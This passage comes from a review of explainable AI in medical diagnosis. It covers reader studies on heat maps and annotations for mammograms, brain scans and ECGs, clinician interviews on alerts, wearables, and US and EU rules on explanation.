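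Neither age, experience nor prior opinion of AI predicted who would benefit from the explanations. People who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to have improved (the correlation between helpfulness ratings and change in error was −0.74). With only ten participants, this is weak support for letting users decide whether to switch explanations on, but that approach would be easy to test.

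### Marks on mammograms and brain scans

Two other experiments found more benefit. In 2026, a team led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan published a study of heat maps in *European Radiology*. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations three times, at least a month apart: alone, with AI advice, and with both the advice and a Grad-CAM heat map. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on a standard scale of suspicion.

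In half of the altered cases, radiologists saw the advice before making their own reading. They followed it in 65 of 180 readings without heat maps and in 32 of 180 with them. In the other half, they saw the advice afterwards, and they wrongly revised their first impression in 61 of 180 readings without heat maps and in 31 of 180 with them.

The true effect of the heat maps may be smaller than this halving. After statistical adjustment, the odds ratios were 0.56 and 0.61, whereas the raw counts give about 0.38 and 0.41. The radiologists also saw the heat maps in the last phase, when they were viewing the examinations for the third time.

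Another problem is that the researchers created the errors by altering the network's recommendation. If the heat map still came from the original network, it explained the original recommendation, and a radiologist could notice that it did not match the altered one. When a network makes its own mistake, the heat map explains the mistaken recommendation and may well support it, as the texts did in the mole experiment.

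The brain-scan study has a stronger design. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) had 125 participants look for bleeding in 50 head CT scans under three conditions: no AI, an AI prediction, and an AI prediction with annotations on the scan. Each participant read every scan in all three conditions, in separate sessions and random order. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, which reports that 50 participants were radiologists and that the AI's advice was right in 80% of cases.

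Annotated advice reduced under-reliance and improved performance, especially on difficult scans with bleeding. The main result is an odds ratio of 1.84 for a correct diagnosis, which would raise the accuracy of someone who is right 80% of the time to about 88%. But this figure compares correct, annotated advice with no AI at all, so it includes the effect of the prediction as well as the annotations, and it doesn't measure how well people caught errors.

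Gaube and colleagues conclude that rejecting correct advice did more harm than accepting incorrect advice. This is partly because 80% of the advice was correct, so participants could reject correct advice on 40 of the 50 scans but could accept incorrect advice on only 10.

Annotations can't help when the model misses something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a separate experiment in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. The radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

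### Why the results disagree

The studies asked people to do different things with different explanations, and the share of wrong outputs varied widely.

| Study | Task | Explanation | Wrong outputs | Effect compared with the prediction alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Cause of respiratory failure | Heat map | Half the AI cases used a biased model | No significant protection from the bias |
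| Kayser and colleagues | Finding on a chest X-ray | Text, heat map or both | 30% | No overall difference |
| Xu and colleagues, lay people | Melanoma or mole | Text | 17% | Better on right outputs, worse on wrong ones |
| Xu and colleagues, physicians | Name of a skin disease | Heat map, similar images or text | About 21% | Prediction alone was best |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Diagnosis from a description and scans | Step-by-step text | 20%, or 25% without the reasoning | 7.2 points better, partly from better advice |
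| Nicolson and colleagues | Age of a fetus | Similar parts of other images | No fixed cut-off for "wrong" | Small gain, not significant |
| Pesapane's team | Suspicion of breast cancer | Heat map | 30% altered on purpose | Readers followed about half as many altered recommendations |
| Gaube and colleagues | Bleeding in the brain | Annotation | 20% | Less under-reliance |

The studies disagree partly because the share of wrong outputs differs between them. An explanation that makes people more willing to accept any advice will raise their accuracy when 20% of outputs are wrong and may lower it when half are. If researchers report only overall accuracy, the same explanation can look helpful in one study and harmful in another.

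The reader's ability to verify the finding seems to matter more. An annotation on a brain scan shows a doctor where to look for blood, the kind of help that Fok and Weld's theory favours. In the fetal-age study, a highlighted patch of skull resembled a patch from another fetus. Sonographers had no independent standard for checking the comparison, because they normally estimate age by measuring the head and have no training in judging it from texture. The biased pneumonia model fell between these cases, because clinicians could see the highlighted bone but not what the model had concluded from it.

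Expertise changes how strongly people respond to advice. In Pesapane's study, less experienced radiologists followed more of the altered advice, and heat maps reduced this the most for them, from 41.7% to 20.0%. However, the study had only two radiologists at each level of experience. The mole experiment shows the danger of responding strongly, since the people who knew the least gained from correct advice but had little protection against wrong advice.

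### Which results carry over to signals

The imaging results may well carry over to 12-lead ECGs. A cardiologist can check a marked beat in seconds, much as a radiologist checks a marked opacity, because both have learned what to look for. The brain-scan results suggest that cardiologists would reject fewer correct alerts about premature beats if the alerts marked those beats. That would help with the problem in Grundgeiger and colleagues' ECG experiment, where participants rejected correct diagnoses.

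The comparison is better evidence for marking a clinical finding than for displaying an attribution. A bleed has a location, but the evidence for atrial fibrillation (AF) is spread across the whole strip, and a heat map may only colour the tall spikes. The brain-scan experiment gives no reason to expect that colouring those spikes would help.

The comparison with X-rays does not hold for wrist data, because nobody can check days of acceleration and heart-rate readings by eye and no medical training teaches people to recognise disease in the raw traces. Software could select one minute for a clinician to inspect, but the clinician would still need to know what that minute should look like in a healthy person. The fetal-age experiment is a closer match for a fall-risk or movement-quality score than any experiment with marked X-rays. It suggests that most of the benefit would come from the score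 itself and that explanations would help some users and hinder others.

Wearers most resemble the lay people who judged moles. Whether text is useful to them could depend on the share of alerts that are false. In the study of Samsung watches described earlier, ten of the 15 people who received AF alerts had no AF on the ECG patch. If two thirds of the predictions in the mole experiment had been wrong, and people had responded as they did, then compared with the prediction alone, text would have lowered accuracy by about 2.7 points instead of raising it by 2.9. This is only a rough illustration, because the mole predictions included reassuring ones, while a watch wearer sees alerts, and people who receive many false alerts may learn to distrust them.

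Failures with images are arguably better evidence about signals than successes are. If clinicians didn't benefit from a heat map that highlighted irrelevant bone on a chest X-ray, a familiar type of image, they seem even less likely to spot an irrelevant stretch of skin-conductance data. But some faults, such as electrode noise in an ECG, are easier to see in signals, whereas low bone density on an X-ray looks normal for an old patient. Heat maps might therefore work better for noisy ECGs than they did for the biased pneumonia model, even if they fail for most other sensor errors.

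A second measurement can help verify an output when nobody can do so by looking at the data. A wearer who gets an irregular-pulse alert can record a 30-second ECG, and a therapist who doubts a movement score can ask the patient to repeat the exercise. An explanation that prompts the right second measurement could be useful even to someone who can't read the original signal. None of these image experiments tested that use, because participants could only look at the case and answer.

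## Interviews, ratings and rules for systems in use

Experiments in which people look at a case and give an answer leave out much of what happens on a ward or at home. Interviews and questionnaires can supply some of this missing information, because clinicians can say when they would open an explanation, what they would do next and who would take the blame for a mistake. These methods are much less useful for finding out whether an explanation reveals that an output is wrong.

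### Heat maps on newborns' breaths

Oprea, Grüne and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainable AI Method Grad-CAM for Breath Classification*, asked twelve people to rate heat maps on recordings from ventilated newborns. A neural network used the flow and pressure of the air to determine, for each breath, whether the baby had breathed alone, the ventilator had delivered the breath, or the baby's effort had triggered the ventilator. It could also return "unclassifiable" or reject the segment as an artefact.

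The network performed poorly. On one minute of data from each of five babies, its accuracy ranged from 34% to 80%, and it recognised only 47% of the breaths the ventilator delivered. The training data included other minutes from the same babies, so accuracy on new patients might be even lower.

Seven of the participants were medical professionals and five were developers. They all explored the same hour of data in a viewer that showed the network's answer, its confidence and the heat map, then rated the network and its explanations from 1 (worst) to 6 (best). The medical professionals rated the network lower than the developers did on every question about its performance, and found its answers especially hard to predict. The two groups rated the explanations about equally. Participants generally found the display useful but questioned the reasons it seemed to show.

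One complaint was that the colour sometimes fell on padding. The network needs five seconds of input, so the software surrounds shorter breaths with zeros. Oprea and colleagues' example breath lasts about 1.6 seconds, so about two thirds of the network's input was padding. Drawing the zeros made the plot confusing, so the viewer extended the first and last values of the breath instead. Participants could therefore see strong colour over a flat line that the network had never received, and they had no way to work out what it meant, even though the map may have been faithful.

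Participants also objected that the map could highlight a meaningful part of the breath even when the network's answer was wrong, as when the network mistook ventilator-delivered breaths for triggered ones. They did not consider the method useful for clinical work in its current form, although most saw potential for research. Most of the medical professionals wanted a more explicit explanation. Because the network was so inaccurate, participants' opinions of the heat maps are hard to separate from their opinions of its answers.

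### Heat maps for blocked coronary arteries

Clinicians also had a lukewarm response to a better network. In *Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial infarction identification*, Riek, Gokhale and colleagues (2024) studied a network that detects heart attacks caused by a blocked coronary artery. Three clinicians each reviewed 100 ECGs from patients with chest pain. They first judged the ordinary ECG, then looked at the heat map and answered questions on a scale from −3 to +3.

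| What the clinicians rated | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical relevance of the heat map | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Helpfulness in identifying or ruling out a blockage | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Confidence in the model's prediction | 1.71 | 0.56 |

The clinicians had more confidence in the predictions than in the heat maps, so their confidence probably came from something else, such as the predictions matching their own readings. The network and the clinicians were about equally accurate on these ECGs (AUROC 0.872 and 0.855). Because the clinicians gave their diagnoses before they saw the heat maps, their accuracy can't be used to judge the maps' effect.

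Their comments are more informative than the averages. The maps often emphasised leads I and aVL, which view the heart from the left, even when other leads showed obvious ST-segment changes. Riek and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to how the network combines the twelve leads. A low relevance rating doesn't show whether the network really relied on those two leads or whether combining the leads put the colour in the wrong place.

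*Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* (2023) had been more critical of Grad-CAM, concluding that its ECG heat maps gave doctors no meaningful insight they could use in practice.

### What intensive-care staff said about alerts

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The interviews took place between February and July 2024 and each lasted 45 to 60 minutes. The interviewers asked participants about their experience, what would make them trust a decision-support tool and what explanations contribute to that trust. They then showed participants two scenarios from a tool that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead.

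In both scenarios, the screen listed the three main factors behind the alert according to each of two explanation methods. For one patient, the top factor from one method was the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm, but the other method did not list that sign. For the other patient, both methods listed the right sign but ranked it differently.

The disagreement did not bother the participants much, as long as the alert was accurate. Twelve of the 14 said they would use an explanation as a prompt to review the patient, alongside everything else they knew. Three pointed out that different reasons can lead to the same decision. One nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because finding out what is wrong with the patient is the staff's job anyway.

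This attitude is sensible when the prediction is correct, as every prediction in the scenarios was. But a nurse on the ward who receives a warning about the next eight hours can't yet know whether it is right, and disagreement between explanations might be one of the few signs that something is wrong. The interviews can't show whether she would notice the disagreement, or whether it would lead her to dismiss a correct alert.

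Rahman also concludes that explanations matter most when a tool is new, and less once clinicians have learned from experience that it works. Participants expected junior staff to need explanations more than senior staff, and complicated diagnoses to need them more than routine tasks such as allocating beds. But none reported experience with an AI-driven tool of this kind. Eleven had used simpler decision-support systems, and three had used only paper charts. Each gave one interview, so the participants and researchers predicted this decline in the need for explanations rather than observing it.

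In their design requests, ten participants asked for information they could act on, such as the trend in a patient's breathing rate. One nurse saw little value in being told that a long hospital stay raises the risk of complications, because everybody knows that and can't do much about it. A model may well use length of stay, so such an explanation could be faithful and still useless at the bedside. Seven participants wanted explanations to be short and optional, and six wanted to know how certain the prediction was or whether it might be biased.

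### Satisfied users and missed errors

Treating good ratings as evidence that an explanation works is risky because of the questions researchers ask. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) collects questionnaire items that include "I am satisfied with the output information that CORONET provides" (CORONET is a decision-support tool) and "I did not find inconsistencies between explanations". Neither item measures whether the model was right, and a user can agree with the second either because there were no inconsistencies or because she missed them.

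A survey about medical images shows that people who value explanations can still miss errors. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) found that 88% of 33 physicians considered it important for AI to explain its diagnosis. The physicians preferred a written report combined with a box around the suspicious area, and rated this combination best for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. Yet across all the explanation methods, 50% of participants trusted false diagnoses. The survey doesn't show that explanations caused this, since that would require a comparison with false diagnoses shown without explanations.

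This is to be expected, because a user who has never seen a particular explanation fail has no basis for marking it down, and an explanation can be clear and match the user's own thinking even when the output is wrong. In Rahman's interviews, 12 of 14 participants linked trust to agreement with their own reasoning. The false alert for atrial fibrillation (AF) in a patient with premature beats would do well by that standard, because its heat map marks the irregular beats a doctor expects to see. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) uses the term "white box paradox" for persuasive explanations that create unwarranted trust in wrong advice.

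Earlier experiments support the same conclusion. People's ratings reflected their understanding of a simulated classifier only when its heat maps were fully correct, and cardiology readers rated faulty explanations about as highly as sound ones. Low ratings deserve more attention than high ones, especially when they include a specific complaint. The complaints about padding and about leads I and aVL, for example, gave developers something to investigate.

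### Time pressure, workflow and responsibility

Interviews are better than reading experiments at showing the working conditions in which people make decisions. In most reading experiments, participants see one case at a time and have nothing else to do. Lee and Chew's participants spent 18 seconds longer on each case when they also saw counterfactuals. At that rate, a nurse who handled 30 alerts in a shift would spend nine more minutes on them, and might reasonably stop opening the explanations. Participants in Rahman's study asked for information they could take in at a glance, and warned that too many false alerts would make staff stop responding.

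On a ward, an explanation can also guide what clinicians check next. Experiments that end with an answer on a screen miss this benefit, as well as some harms. One junior doctor told Rahman's team that such tools become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust data in black and white more than someone's intuition. Colleagues could then settle an argument using a heat map that nobody has checked.

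In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (November 2026), Mingels and Penders reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The interviews were originally for a study of what information people need about AI decision support. Mingels and Penders used them to examine how people decide what counts as relevant knowledge, what makes a system valuable, and who is responsible for its use.

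The clinicians mainly wanted to know how to act on an output within their existing routine, whereas the AI experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians learned some of what they knew about a system by trying it out. An attribution chart fits the experts' idea of useful information better than the clinicians', which may be one reason medical staff ask for something more explicit.

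Both trust and accountability depended largely on institutions, such as the hospital that had approved the system. The clinicians also reported little legal, organisational or practical support for responding to uncertainty or errors. These findings matter for the argument that explanations help catch errors, because its last premise is that the user acts on a mismatch. A doctor who suspects that an alert is wrong may still follow it if overruling it would make her solely responsible. The reanalysis covered 16 interviews, too few to estimate how often this happens.

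Legal worries may also shape what doctors want from an explanation. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, interviewed ten physicians about where they expect a medical AI system to make errors. They start from the observation that physicians are, and feel, responsible for patient outcomes, and so act as a buffer between patients and harmful AI outputs. A doctor in that position might want an explanation as a record that justifies her decision later, which is a different purpose from noticing an error now.

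### Patients and wearers

Xuan Zhu (2026) of the Mayo Clinic, who studied the labelling of AI-enabled devices, notes that research on the information patients prefer is limited.

*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report from November, describes a comparison of physicians and patient proxies (people standing in for patients) in clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the proxies were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals. People may like counterfactuals because they sound like medical advice, which would be worrying. A news report about scenarios is also weak evidence of how people respond to a real alert on their own wrist.

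How an explanation is presented can matter more than its content. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) tested explanations of a cancer-risk tool with members of the public, representing patients, and medical students, representing practitioners. Participants said they understood and trusted an occlusion-based explanation more than SHAP. But when the researchers took format into account, only the written version of the occlusion explanation did better than the SHAP chart, so participants probably preferred the text rather than the method. Text also made lay people more likely than any other format did to accept wrong predictions about moles, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* points out that the doctor then has to talk the patient out of a wrong diagnosis.

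Consumer watches often give a result with little explanation. The ECG app described at the start shows a category such as "atrial fibrillation" and stores the 30-second trace, but neither explains why the software chose that category. The counting rule for background alerts would be easy to explain. An Apple Watch, for example, could show how many of its recent pulse readings were irregular. This explanation would be faithful to the counting rule and understandable to the wearer, but it would not explain why the software classified each reading as irregular or help the wearer tell AF from a loose strap.

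### Explanations in products

Commercial ECG software already uses heat maps. On its page *ECGxplain™*, the manufacturer Powerful Medical describes a PMcardio feature that shows a heat map with a confidence score for each lead. One example is a blocked artery at the front of the heart. The company presents explainability as a way to reduce differences in how clinicians read ECGs. More uniform readings are an improvement only if clinicians agree on the right answer, and examples chosen by the company can't show whether they do.

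None of the interview and rating studies described here measured the error detection rate in everyday use. This would be hard to measure well, because researchers would need to find out what was really wrong with each patient, including those whose alerts the staff dismissed. Treatment can also make a correct alert look false afterwards, if a nurse responds to it and prevents the deterioration. ECG alerts are easier to study, since cardiologists can review the stored traces later without knowing what the first doctor decided.

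### US rules on software that analyses signals

In the US, a rule about explaining recommendations helps determine whether software counts as a medical device. In 2016, Congress exempted clinical decision support software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that health professionals must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

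Models that interpret body signals fail the first criterion for the exemption, which excludes software that acquires, processes or analyses a medical image or "a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system". FDA slides list detecting arrhythmias on an ECG as an example. The law firm Frier Levitt explains that software with such inputs remains a regulated device. The maker of an arrhythmia detector therefore can't obtain the exemption by adding a good explanation. The fourth criterion doesn't require the maker to add one either, because it is only a condition for the exemption.

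The boundary depends partly on how often a device measures. According to the FDA's slides, routine vital signs taken at separate clinical encounters generally don't form a pattern. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) quotes the guidance's description of signal acquisition through "continuous, near-continuous, or otherwise streaming measurement", and describes the new wording as more a clarification than a change. A wristband that records all day would fail the first criterion, while a tool that uses a nurse's occasional blood-pressure readings might pass it but would still have to meet the other three.

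An alert to the wearer is also harder to exempt, because the exemption is for software that supports health professionals. CITI Program, a training provider, notes that decision support for patients and caregivers generally counts as a medical device and that the guidance is not binding.

### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act regulates explanation more directly. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and if device law requires an outside body to assess that device. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs such an assessment, but a fitness tracker sold without a medical purpose usually does not. The table summarises three articles of the Act as adopted in 2024.

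| Article | Main requirement | Does it cover high-risk medical devices? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Deployers, such as hospitals, must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Instructions must describe accuracy, limits and, where applicable, the system's ability to explain its output. | Yes |
| 14 | The people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output, stay aware of over-reliance, and disregard or override the output. | Yes |
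| 86 | People can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. | Only if the use is also on a separate list, Annex III |

Article 13 of the Act requires an output that deployers can interpret, and the words "where applicable" leave room for systems that don't explain each output separately. A manufacturer could argue that clear instructions and accuracy figures are enough. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* therefore goes too far in claiming that the Act will require any AI system in clinical practice to explain its reasoning to users.

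Article 86 of the EU AI Act, "Right to explanation of individual decision-making", covers only decisions based on high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III. That list includes emergency triage of patients and the pricing of health insurance, but not heart monitors or seizure detectors as such. A patient who wants to know why a monitor raised an alert may therefore have no claim under this article. Where the article does apply, it requires an explanation of the AI's role in the decision, but not an attribution or any other technical method.

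*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to a European Parliament summary, high-risk obligations will now start on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation, including medical devices. Mondaq's *EU AI Act omnibus provisional deal announced*, written before the final text, noted that medical devices had not received the exemption given to machinery and would probably remain subject to both the AI Act and device law.

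These articles offer less to wearers than to hospitals. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so the information that Article 13 requires for deployers is not aimed at someone wearing a watch at home. For clinicians, Article 14 names over-reliance as a risk but does not set a minimum rate at which users must detect errors.
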